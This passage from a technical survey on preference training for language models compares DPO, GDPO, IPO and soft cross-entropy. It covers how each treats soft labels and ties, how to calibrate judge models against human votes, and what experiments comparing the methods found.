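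Its growth is slower than DPO's only for a while. Suppose a gap can move freely and changes at a rate equal to the push in the table above, starting from zero. It then grows as follows:

| Training time | DPO | GDPO, p = 0.95 | GDPO, p = 0.55 | Soft cross-entropy, p = 0.95 | Soft cross-entropy, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
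| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Early in training, GDPO gives the clear pair a much larger gap than the close one, as intended. But the loss multiplies the close pair's gap by 0.1, so that gap must be ten times as large before the gradient fades. After long training, the pair on which raters were almost evenly split therefore has the largest gap.

Furuta and colleagues measured the gap while training language models on household planning tasks and on Anthropic's harmlessness data. DPO widened the gap and sharply lowered the likelihood of both winners and losers, whereas GDPO widened the gap more moderately. This fits the early rows of the table. The researchers chose their final models from checkpoints saved before the outputs began to exceed the length limit, which tends to exclude very long training runs. The measurement is good evidence that GDPO slows the gap's growth in runs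 of normal length, but it doesn't show that the gap would level off.

### Geometric IPO

The same averaging can be applied to IPO. Furuta and colleagues print the geometric IPO loss, in the notation used here, as

(2p − 1)² · (m − 1/(2β))²

Here the label only sets the pair's weight. Every pair has the same finite target, 1/(2β), and a pair labeled 0.95 gets 81 times the weight of a pair labeled 0.55.

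But the printed formula isn't what the substitution gives. Replacing m with (2p − 1)m in the IPO loss yields ((2p − 1)m − 1/(2β))², which is lowest at m = 1/(2β(2p − 1)). The gradient formula in the same paper agrees with this second version. The difference is large for close pairs. With β = 0.1, the target margins are:

| Label p | IPO with a soft target | Geometric IPO as printed | Geometric IPO by substitution |
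|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.6 |

The second version has the same oddity as GDPO in long training, because the most closely matched pairs get the largest targets. For geometric IPO with a weight that doesn't change the target, the printed loss is the one to use.

### What a weight changes

For DPO, the simplest pure weight multiplies the whole loss by 2p − 1. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, do this with labels from a small model trained on human preferences. In single runs, their method did better than keeping only the most confident pairs and than three other weighting formulas. These results support weighting over filtering, but they don't show whether a weight is better than a target, because the main comparisons don't include soft cross-entropy on the same labels.

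If each pair's gap could move freely and training never stopped, a pure weight would make no difference to where the gap ends up. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula. If a fraction q of the recorded votes favors A, and votes for A and B have weights g₊ and g₋, the best gap is

logit(q) + log(g₊/g₋)

A weight that is the same whichever answer wins cancels out. *TUR-DPO* (2026) also shows that a loss weighted this way still recovers the true preference probability. This is reassuring for real votes. But if the recorded winner is always the answer a judge model rates as more likely to win, q is 1 for every pair, and no positive weight makes the gap finite.

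A weight that depends on the vote moves the target. Suppose raters are evenly split, but those who prefer A are 95% sure and those who prefer B are only 60% sure. Weighting each vote by 2p − 1, where p is the rater's confidence, gives 0.9 to votes for A and 0.2 to votes for B. The best gap is then log 4.5, or about 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% preference for A even though only half of the raters prefer it. A developer may want this result if strong opinions should count for more, but it no longer estimates the share of raters who prefer A.

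Soft cross-entropy fits the same formula because a soft target of p counts the pair twice, once as a win for A with weight p and once as a win for B with weight 1 − p.

Weights also matter when pairs share parameters and can't all have the gap they want. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in one pair with a share of 0.95 and the shorter answer in another with a share of 0.55, and the model can learn only a single gap for length:

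| Use of the label | Best gap in favor of length | Predicted share for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | 0.85 | 70% |
| DPO loss multiplied by 2p − 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| GDPO | 3.0 | 95% |

Soft cross-entropy reproduces the average share for the longer answer, which is (0.95 + 0.45)/2, or 70%. Under both kinds of weighting, the clearer pair, with its 95% share, dominates. GDPO has a finite optimum here only because the majority prefers the longer answer in one pair and the shorter answer in the other.

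Targets and weights are easy to confuse. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its soft labels as adaptive loss weights, but its formula is soft cross-entropy, so the labels are targets. A pair labeled 0.5 still affects training, unlike a pair with a weight of zero.

### What should happen to a tie?

For a label of exactly 0.5, the GDPO loss is constant, so the pair has no effect on training. Soft cross-entropy, by contrast, pulls the reward gap between the two responses towards zero whenever training on other pairs has made it nonzero.

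Furuta and colleagues object that this causes unnecessary updates, since it forces the likelihoods of two equally good answers to balance. In DPO, however, a gap of zero means that the ratio of the two likelihoods is the same as in the reference model, not that the likelihoods are equal. If the reference model produces A ten times as often as B, a tie trains the new model towards that same ratio. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives this and concludes that ties act as regularisation, holding the model near the reference.

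Their experiments come closest to testing the two treatments directly. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They compared ordinary DPO with two older statistical models of ties, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. Both models pull the gap of a tied pair to zero. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people notice a difference only above some threshold, and with a threshold of zero its slope for a tie is exactly twice that of soft cross-entropy at p = 0.5.

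The table gives the gaps on new Chinese–English pairs at β = 0.1, as a mean and standard deviation:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties left out | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, ties recorded as ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties recorded as ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Leaving ties out, as GDPO does when a label is exactly 0.5, didn't keep their gaps small. The gaps averaged near zero, but most were so large that the model predicted a near-certain winner, sometimes one answer and sometimes the other.

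Chen and colleagues also plotted task performance against KL divergence from the reference model, for translation and for summaries of Reddit posts. Recording ties as wins hurt performance. Modelling them as ties gave about the same performance as leaving them out, at a smaller divergence. This favors using the soft label as a target rather than a weight when two answers really are about equally good. The comparison is imperfect because the two tie models also change the loss for clear pairs. For instance, the Rao–Kupper version subtracts 1.1 from the gap between winner and loser in every clear pair.

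The right treatment depends on what a label of 0.5 means. If a large panel splits evenly, or careful raters call two answers equally good, the 0.5 is information about the answers, and training should use it as a target. For example, training on a 0.5 label for two equally good answers of different lengths teaches the model that length alone doesn't earn a higher reward.

A weight of zero is right if a label of 0.5 only means that nobody knows which answer is better. A judge model can easily produce such labels. Furuta and colleagues present each pair to the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. If a judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 0.5, even when one answer is much better. Using 0.5 as the target would then pull the two rewards together and wrongly teach the model that the answers are equally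 good.

A weight is also useful when a vote may not be genuine. Luo and colleagues flag votes that contradict a trained model's gaps and reduce their weight. In their language-model experiments, at most half of the flagged votes had actually been flipped, so reversing all of them would have introduced at least as many errors as it removed.

A label such as 0.7 raises the same question. On contested pairs, Pan and colleagues score a model by how close its predictions are to 0.5. This works when raters split evenly, but when they split 70 to 30 it rewards the model for understating the majority. A model can also score well without preference training. On one dataset, the score was 0.920 before preference training and 0.921 after training with Pan and colleagues' method.

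One can also use p as the target and weight the pair separately by the strength of the evidence, as happens when each vote has its own row in the dataset. An evenly split panel then still pulls the gap towards zero, while a pair nobody has judged has no effect.

### A bandit with 100 actions

Furuta and colleagues argue that fitting preferences accurately can be the wrong goal. They illustrate this with a bandit, a simple decision problem in which one picks an action and receives its reward. There are 100 actions, and the reward rises linearly along the row. The training data consist of 500,000 samples from a distribution with two peaks, at actions 20 and 70. They paired the samples, labelled the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, and fitted a reward function r with each loss. From each reward they computed a policy, meaning a probability for each action, as

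π(y) ∝ π_data(y) · exp(r(y))

This is the DPO solution with β = 1 and the data distribution as the reference model.

The policy trained with soft cross-entropy fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed in a low-reward region, near a peak in the data. DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with high rewards. Furuta and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. Preference modelling aims to match a distribution, while greedy decoding uses only the language model's most likely token at each step.

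They report a similar contrast for language models trained on planning tasks. All the methods predicted the judge's preferences well on pairs like those in training. On pairs containing plans by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 61% and 67%. Soft cross-entropy was the most accurate on average, but GDPO won more often when the judge compared the models' own outputs.

The DPO result in the bandit depends on how the hard labels were made. If they were individual votes drawn with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, DPO would on average learn the same rewards as soft cross-entropy. Their results differ, which suggests that the hard label was always the more probable winner. In that case, the DPO and GDPO losses have no finite optimum, and the policies reported for these methods depend on when training stopped.

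### A smaller β does the same thing

The mismatch in the bandit comes from the choice of β as much as from the loss. Suppose the data contain action 20 four times as often as action 70, and 73% of raters prefer action 70, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the odds of action 70 against action 20 are e/4, or 0.68, so the low-reward action remains more likely. If a method exaggerates the gap to 2, the odds become e²/4, or 1.85, and action 70 becomes more likely. Keeping the correct gap of 1 and setting β to 0.5 gives the same odds.

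A developer who wants the most likely output to have a high reward can therefore fit the rewards correctly and choose a smaller β. This separates the estimate of how much better one answer is from the choice of how far the model should move towards it. GDPO mixes the two by exaggerating the rewards, in a way that depends on the labels and the length of training.

If soft cross-entropy recovers the true rewards in the bandit, GDPO can at best match its expected reward in a fair comparison, where both policies have the same KL divergence from the data distribution. With the true reward r, the policy proportional to π_data(y) · exp(r(y)/β) exactly solves the KL-penalised problem behind DPO, so no other policy with the same divergence can have a higher expected reward.

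Language models learn from limited data and share parameters across pairs, so for them the question is empirical. No comparison of GDPO and soft cross-entropy at matched KL divergence appears to have been published. In their main experiments, Furuta and colleagues used β = 0.3 for GDPO and 0.1 for both DPO and soft cross-entropy on the dialogue and planning data, and 0.5 for all three on summaries. They attribute GDPO's larger β on the dialogue and planning data to the factor 2p − 1, which shrinks the gradient. In a search between 0.1 and 0.5 on the planning data, GDPO worked best at 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. Since 0.1 was the smallest value tested, DPO might have done better with a smaller one. The reported search didn't include soft cross-entropy, for which a smaller β is the obvious remedy.

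Equal values of β would not make the comparison fair either, because the same β changes the model by different amounts under different losses. *AlphaDPO* (2024) recommends looking at performance and divergence together, since a slightly higher win rate is often not worth a much larger divergence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this by training DPO and several variants on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotting performance against KL divergence for each. It also notes that performance typically rises and then falls as the divergence grows. A comparison at a single β can therefore test one method before its peak and another after it.

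Running the same experiment with GDPO and soft cross-entropy on the same soft labels would show whether weighting pairs has an advantage of its own. If the two curves coincided, GDPO's benefit would come from moving the model further, which a smaller β could also do. If GDPO's curve were higher, the choice of β alone could not explain the objective mismatch.

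## When can a model's probabilities stand in for votes?

A model's probabilities can stand in for votes if they match how often the people whose preferences matter would choose each answer. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge model that gives A 99% picks the right winner, but its label implies a reward gap of 4.6 instead of 0.85.

Developers get soft labels from models mainly to save money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

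### Getting a fraction out of a model

The most direct method uses the judge's next-token probabilities. Lee and colleagues show the judge a text and two numbered responses and end the prompt with "Preferred Response=". They then take the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and normalise them:

p = e^(ℓ₁)/(e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂)) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the rest on other tokens, the label is 0.7. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the reward gap that the label implies.

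Judges often favor an answer because of its position, and Lee and colleagues found that smaller models do this most often. Like Furuta and colleagues, they therefore average the probabilities from both orders, but this can move the label towards 0.5. Suppose the correct label for A is 0.7, and coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. The judge gives A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.24 when it comes second, which averages 0.59. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability would give exactly 0.7, provided that position shifts the log-odds by a constant.

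Lee and colleagues also have the judge explain which response is better, append the explanation to the prompt, and then read off the two token probabilities as before. Reasoning first consistently improved agreement with human preferences. But the explanation usually concludes that one response is better, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. To get a fraction, a developer can sample the reasoning several times and count how often A wins. This measures how much the judge varies between samples, which need not resemble how much people disagree. If A wins in all ten samples, the label is 1 and the best gap is infinite, as with a unanimous panel.

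The logistic function converts the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses into a probability. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss already puts the scores on the right scale in principle, but ratings from 1 to 10 need the scaling factor γ introduced earlier.

### What calibration measures

A calibrated judge's label of 0.7 matches a 70% preference on average. The usual measure of how far a judge falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compute it by sorting the predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

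ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |freq_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, conf_b is the average predicted probability and freq_b is how often the predicted outcome occurred. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs:

| Judge's average probability for its favorite | Pairs | Share of votes for that answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
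| 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.087. A seemingly small ECE like this can come with a large error in the implied reward gap, because the logit is steep near 1. In the last row, the judge's labels imply a gap of 2.94, but the votes support only 1.39.

Calibration is also measured on averages, so errors within a bin can cancel. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two seasons. If it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other, the forecasts are calibrated overall but wrong in both seasons. Similarly, a judge might give 0.7 to a hundred pairs when people split evenly on half of them and 90% prefer the same answer on each of the rest. Its ECE is zero, but the correct gaps are 0 for the first half and 2.2 for the second, while the 0.7 label gives 0.85 for every pair. At the extreme,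 a judge that gives 0.5 to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the answers come in random order, but a model trained on its labels learns nothing about people's preferences. A developer therefore also needs a measure that compares predictions with votes pair by pair, such as mean squared error.

Calibration is always relative to a group of people. If 80% of crowdworkers and 30% of specialists prefer the same medical answer, no single label can match both groups' vote shares.

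Many published calibration figures compare a model's confidence with a benchmark's correct answers, not with a group's votes. For example, *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% for a reward model after fitting a conversion from score differences to probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 5.2% for its best model, compared with 26.7% for the untrained base model. In this kind of calibration, a confidence of 0.7 means that the model picks the correct answer in 70% of such cases, even if people would be unanimous about every one of them. The probability describes the model's uncertainty and may be a poor guide to how people's votes would split.

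A reward model's accuracy is a partial guide to its calibration. Among reward models tested on RewardBench 2, where each question has four candidate answers, Thies and colleagues found that more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. The link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that small errors in these tasks can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

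### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the first project to train a language model on another model's preferences, compared soft labels with hard ones. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They generated two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A pretrained language model then chose between the answers in a multiple-choice question, following one of 16 written principles drawn at random. Its normalised probabilities for the two options served as the soft label. The researchers trained a preference model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

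Soft labels gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, which they had checked on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had written and ranked the answers to those questions themselves, so the check compared the probabilities with their own judgement, not with vote shares.

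When a labelling model already trained to be helpful reasoned step by step, its labels came out near 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping moves any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so the main experiments used 40–60%.

Each clamp limits the optimal reward gap for a pair. With a range of 20–80%, the largest gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and with 40–60% it is 0.41. An unclamped label of 0.99 would give 4.60. When almost all labels are near 0 or 1, the narrower clamp turns those into 0.4 or 0.6. This is label smoothing with ε = 0.4, so the labels record only which answer won, and the clamp determines the size of the gap.

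The clamp may have helped for a reason unrelated to calibration. It applied to the harmlessness labels but not to the human comparisons for helpfulness. Shrinking the harmlessness gaps by a factor of about eleven, from 4.60 to 0.41, has roughly the same effect as making the KL penalty eleven times as strong on harmful prompts. The assistant then stays closer to its starting point on those prompts, which would also make its responses less extreme.

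The comparison provides some evidence, but not much, because Bai and colleagues give no figures for it and list it among strategies that seemed to help qualitatively. They note that soft labels would require several samples of reasoning per pair, but they did not train on the fraction of samples favoring each response, which is the obvious alternative to clamping. In a separate accuracy test, averaging the probabilities from five samples gave a small further gain.

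### How well do current judges match human votes?

The best evidence on pairwise human votes comes from LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judge models score about 25,000 pairs each. Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, and the differences were averaged. Leaving out ties, judges and people chose the same answer in 53% of the pairs with the smallest average differences and in 85% of those with a difference above 4. So the size of the difference helps predict how likely people are to agree with the judge.

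To turn s into a probability, they fitted γ in σ(γs) to individual human votes. The best values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, depending on the judge. These values fall between the 0.3 and 0.69 that earlier methods applied to rating differences, although the rating procedures differ. For a three-point difference, the fitted values give labels from 0.75 to 0.86. For one judge, Qwen3-32B, fitting γ lowered the ECE from 0.14 with the raw score (γ = 1) to 0.03.

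Kargi and Salinas then used the labels to estimate the strength of 55 language models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Hard verdicts put the models in nearly the right order but too far apart, because a narrow win counted as much as a decisive one. Majority votes exaggerate gaps for the same reason. Soft labels reduced the average error from 46 Elo points to 18 (from 0.26 to 0.10 in units of reward gap) and hardly changed the ranking. The calibration carried over to models whose human votes were not used to fit γ. It was less reliable on other collections of votes, where some Qwen judges failed, and Kargi and Salinas recommend rechecking it whenever the prompts or models change.

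*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports a much smaller test, which compares a judge's confidence with agreement between people. Two of the authors separately chose the answer that a student with a given profile would prefer. They agreed in 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and in 82% where it was most confident. Two people who each choose the judge's favorite with probability 0.9 would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the judge's probabilities fit the observed disagreement well. But two authors are a poor sample of the people whose preferences a developer wants to learn.

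Results are worse for small judges tested against full distributions of ratings. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human one, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.83 if they don't overlap. The table gives the distances for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 14 benchmarks and separately for human preferences between pieces of code. Temperature scaling divides all the judge's log-probabilities by one fitted number. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible because it fits separate parameters for the different ratings. The last method in the table adds a learned correction to the judge's internal activations.

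| Method | 14 benchmarks | Code preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.608 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.576 |
| Correction of internal activations | 0.352 | 0.546 |

Temperature scaling closed less than half of the distance between the raw judge and the best method. Code preferences remained the hardest benchmark to match. Some of the remaining distance comes from the human data, since a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the population. A judge that correctly predicts an 80–20 split in the population is still at a distance of 0.27 from a panel that happens to be unanimous. All the judges in the study were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

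*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the ways of extracting a probability. Its targets came from another model, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash voted ten times on each pair, each time as a randomly chosen persona. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column is the average change in an answer's probability when the two answers swap places.

| Source of the probability | Mean squared error | ECE | Change with order |
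|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.22 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| Share of 30 reasoning samples | 0.122 | 0.137 | not reported |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.19 |
| Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.12 |
| Stated by a judge fine-tuned on votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.10 |

Repeated sampling did poorly, and more samples would not have helped much. Going from 10 to 30 samples lowered the squared error only from 0.125 to 0.122. The error from sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so even an unlimited number would have left an error of about 0.120. Nearly all of the error came from a mismatch between the variation in the judge's answers and the spread of the votes.

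The last two rows of the table also show why the ECE alone is not enough. Temperature scaling gave the lower ECE, but the fine-tuned judge came closer to the vote shares of individual pairs.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned that judge by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability it states and y is a single vote, coded 1 or 0. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true vote share, so training needs only one vote per pair. Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, but the comparison changes both the training method and the data. Their only test on human labels used the majority choice of three annotators, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities match human vote shares.

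### A temperature error acts like a different β

Some calibration errors are harmless if the developer tunes β. Suppose a judge multiplies every correct log-odds by a factor k, so that its label for a true share of p is σ(k · logit(p)). A DPO model that fits this label has the margin

m = k · logit(p)/β = logit(p)/(β/k)

If a judge's log-odds are k times the correct ones, training on its labels gives the same margin as training on correct labels with β/k in place of β. For example, if k = 2, a true share of 0.7 becomes a label of 0.84, and training on such labels with β = 0.1 has the same solution as training on correct labels with β = 0.05. The same holds for a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. A developer who chooses β by final performance therefore corrects for the judge's temperature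 without measuring it.

This equivalence requires the model to fit all the labels. In the earlier example, where the model had a single gap for length, shares of 95% and 45% for the longer answer gave a gap of 0.85. Doubling the log-odds turns these labels into 99.7% and 40%, and their average gives a gap of 0.84. Halving β would have doubled the margin, but the overconfident labels leave it almost unchanged.

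Other errors can't be undone by any choice of β. The table compares three distortions of the label, including a judge that adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer:

| Share preferring the longer answer | Correct gap | Log-odds doubled | Labels clamped to 40–60% | Length bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.69 | −0.41 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.41 | 1.85 |
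| 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.41 | 3.20 |

Doubling preserves the ratio of any two gaps. Clamping makes a 90% favorite look no better than a 70% favorite. The length bias reverses the preference in the first row, and changing β only makes the wrong preference stronger or weaker. Averaging over both orders doesn't correct the reversal either, because the same answer is longer in both.

A single temperature can also hide errors that differ between kinds of prompt. If a judge is overconfident about jokes and underconfident about arithmetic, one fitted temperature may calibrate it overall but leave it miscalibrated on both. Calibration errors differ between judges too, so *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that first uses human judgements to estimate a separate temperature for each judge and each aspect of quality.

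The human labels used to fit the temperature also matter. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the usual practice of treating one class as the certain answer, even where annotators disagree. For a pair with a true share of 0.7, for example, fitting to majority labels from panels of ten would push the gap towards 2.2 instead of 0.85. Fitting to individual votes, as Kargi and Salinas do, avoids this problem.

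### Distilling a reward model

In the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, the squared loss for matching a reward model's gap is

[r(x, A) − r(x, B) − βm]²

The loss doesn't require votes, so a developer can apply it to any number of unlabelled pairs. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the model that minimises the loss is the one that maximises the reward under the KL penalty. This result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Real datasets cover only a tiny part of the possible answers, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply in practice.

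Even where distillation and soft cross-entropy have the same optimum, they differ in how strongly they correct the model's gap. Suppose the gap is 2.4 below its target. The slope of soft cross-entropy is −0.53 if the target is 0.85, but only −0.09 if the target is 4.6. The slope of the squared loss used in distillation is −4.8 in both cases. Distillation therefore pushes the model toward large target gaps as strongly as toward small ones, including any that the reward model has exaggerated. Distillation also makes the link between temperature and β exact, since multiplying all the rewards by k gives the same optimum as replacing β with β/k, even when the model can't fit every pair.

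A reward model trained on the same votes adds no new information about what people prefer, but it can still help by smoothing out noise across similar pairs. If it has memorised the votes, however, it will produce preference gaps as extreme as those from hard labels. One precaution is to train it on half the pairs and use it to label the other half.

Several reward models may fit the votes about equally well and still give different rewards. Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version, which looks for the language model with the best worst-case improvement over the reference model across a set of reward models. They prove that, of the models that are optimal for each reward in the set, the solution is the one closest to the reference model. In training, they approximate this by matching the language model to whichever reward model currently fits it best and adding a penalty for moving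 away from the reference model. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very large one will contain some reward that penalises any change.

The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences serving as the ground truth. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share won by the longer summary varied across sets from 20% to 80%. Five reward models were then trained on subsets with different proportions of long winners. When shorter summaries won at least half of the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from all five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model did best.

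The set of reward models worked because its members had different biases. If the training data favored short summaries, the language model often matched a reward model that favored long ones. A set made from different checkpoints of one reward model did not help. But building the useful set required knowing in advance that length was the problem. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no artificial bias, the gain was small. A judge preferred the pessimistic method's answers in 49.7% of comparisons and DPO's in 46.9%.

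### Labels that change during training

The model in training can also produce its own soft labels. Zhu and colleagues proposed one such method, iterative data smoothing, in 2024. Fisch and colleagues describe it as using a trained model to replace the data's labels with soft ones during preference training. The aim is to keep the model from fitting noise in individual votes.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows how much harm a single comparison can do when the worse answer happens to win. If two answers differ by 1 in reward, the worse one still wins 27% of comparisons. When a bad answer appears only once in the data and wins, training can raise its probability a lot, even if the model is kept close to the reference model. Training can also spoil a model that already produces a good answer if that answer appears only once and loses. The paper constructs examples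 with three possible answers in which DPO and IPO lose substantial reward with a probability of at least 10%, however many other comparisons the data contain.

POWER-DL combines a new training objective with dynamic labels. The labels change during training to shrink the gradient for pairs with little support in the data, so the model stays closer to where it started on those pairs. POWER-DL scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the dynamic labels contribute.

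A simplified rule makes the effect of changing labels easier to see. Suppose the gap z of an isolated pair moves at a rate of η(p − σ(z)), as in ordinary training, while the label p moves towards the model's prediction at a rate of λ(σ(z) − p). Both rates are proportional to the same difference, so the gap rises by η/λ for every unit that the label falls. Starting from a gap of 0 and a hard label of 1, training stops where p = σ(z) and z = (η/λ)(1 − p):

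| η/λ | Final label | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.36 |

The gap is now finite, but its size depends only on the two speeds the developer chose. For isolated pairs, the rule is therefore conservative DPO with a smoothing rate that the developer sets indirectly.

The outcome changes when the model has already learned from other pairs. Suppose that training has given this pair a gap of −2, so the model predicts that B will win, but the recorded vote is for A. With η/λ = 1, the label falls from 1 to 0.23, which favors B. This helps if the vote was a mistake, but if the prediction was wrong, it removes evidence that would have corrected the model. For example, a model that happens to see many pairs in which the longer answer won early in training may learn to favor length and then relabel votes for shorter answers.

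Keeping the original vote as a fixed part of the target prevents this but loses the finite gap. The target is then always (1 − λ)y + λσ(z), where y is the original label and λ is now a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss is (1 − λ)(σ(z) − y), which is the ordinary slope multiplied by a constant, so training is slower but has the same optimum, which is infinite for a hard label. A developer who lets the labels drift can instead hold out some votes from training and relabeling, and check whether the model's predictions for those pairs get better or worse.

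## Which methods win in experiments, and why do the results conflict?

No method wins in every experiment. Soft cross-entropy lost to DPO by 7 percentage points when Furuta and colleagues trained a model to write household plans, but beat it by 23 when Cho and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit votes. rDPO was the best method when Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran a test on film reviews, but the worst in the LLaMA 7B experiment. Much of the conflict probably arises because the losses move the model different distances from its starting point, and tests differ in whether moving further raises the score.

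### Household plans with labels from PaLM

Furuta and colleagues built a dataset of about 60,000 pairs from everyday goals such as "see a movie". Each pair combined a person's plan with one from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, and rounding them gave the hard labels for DPO. The trained model was the smaller PaLM 2-XS. PaLM 2-L then compared its plans for 861 new goals with plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-4:

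| Method | Wins against PaLM 2-L | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.7% | 24.5% |
| Soft cross-entropy | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| DPO | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| GDPO | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Soft cross-entropy did even worse when the researchers removed every pair with a label of 0.8 or more. Its win rate against PaLM 2-L fell to 68.6%, while DPO reached 84.8% and GDPO 86.9%. Without those pairs, no target gap exceeds 1.39, so soft cross-entropy tends to change the model little. DPO treats a label of 0.6 as a certain win, so it keeps widening the gap between the two responses.

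On other data, soft cross-entropy trailed DPO only slightly or not at all. DPO led by 86.2% to 83.3% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the two were level on the harmlessness data. When the researchers trained one model on both kinds of data, soft cross-entropy beat DPO by one to two points on each.

Poor preference modelling doesn't explain the deficit on the household plans, since soft cross-entropy predicted PaLM's preferences best on average.

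In another experiment, the model being trained labelled its own new plans, with soft labels computed from its current reward gap. GDPO did best. DPO made the model worse because it rounds the labels, so a self-assigned label of 0.51 becomes a certain win. The model can't learn anything from soft cross-entropy here, because the label equals its own prediction and the slope σ(z) − p is zero. GDPO uses the label as a weight, so it still pushes the model to become more confident in its existing predictions. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether soft labels work better as targets or as weights.

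All these results come from one training run per setting. The paper reports that GDPO's improvements are statistically significant, but its test measures variation between prompts, not between training runs.

### Reddit votes

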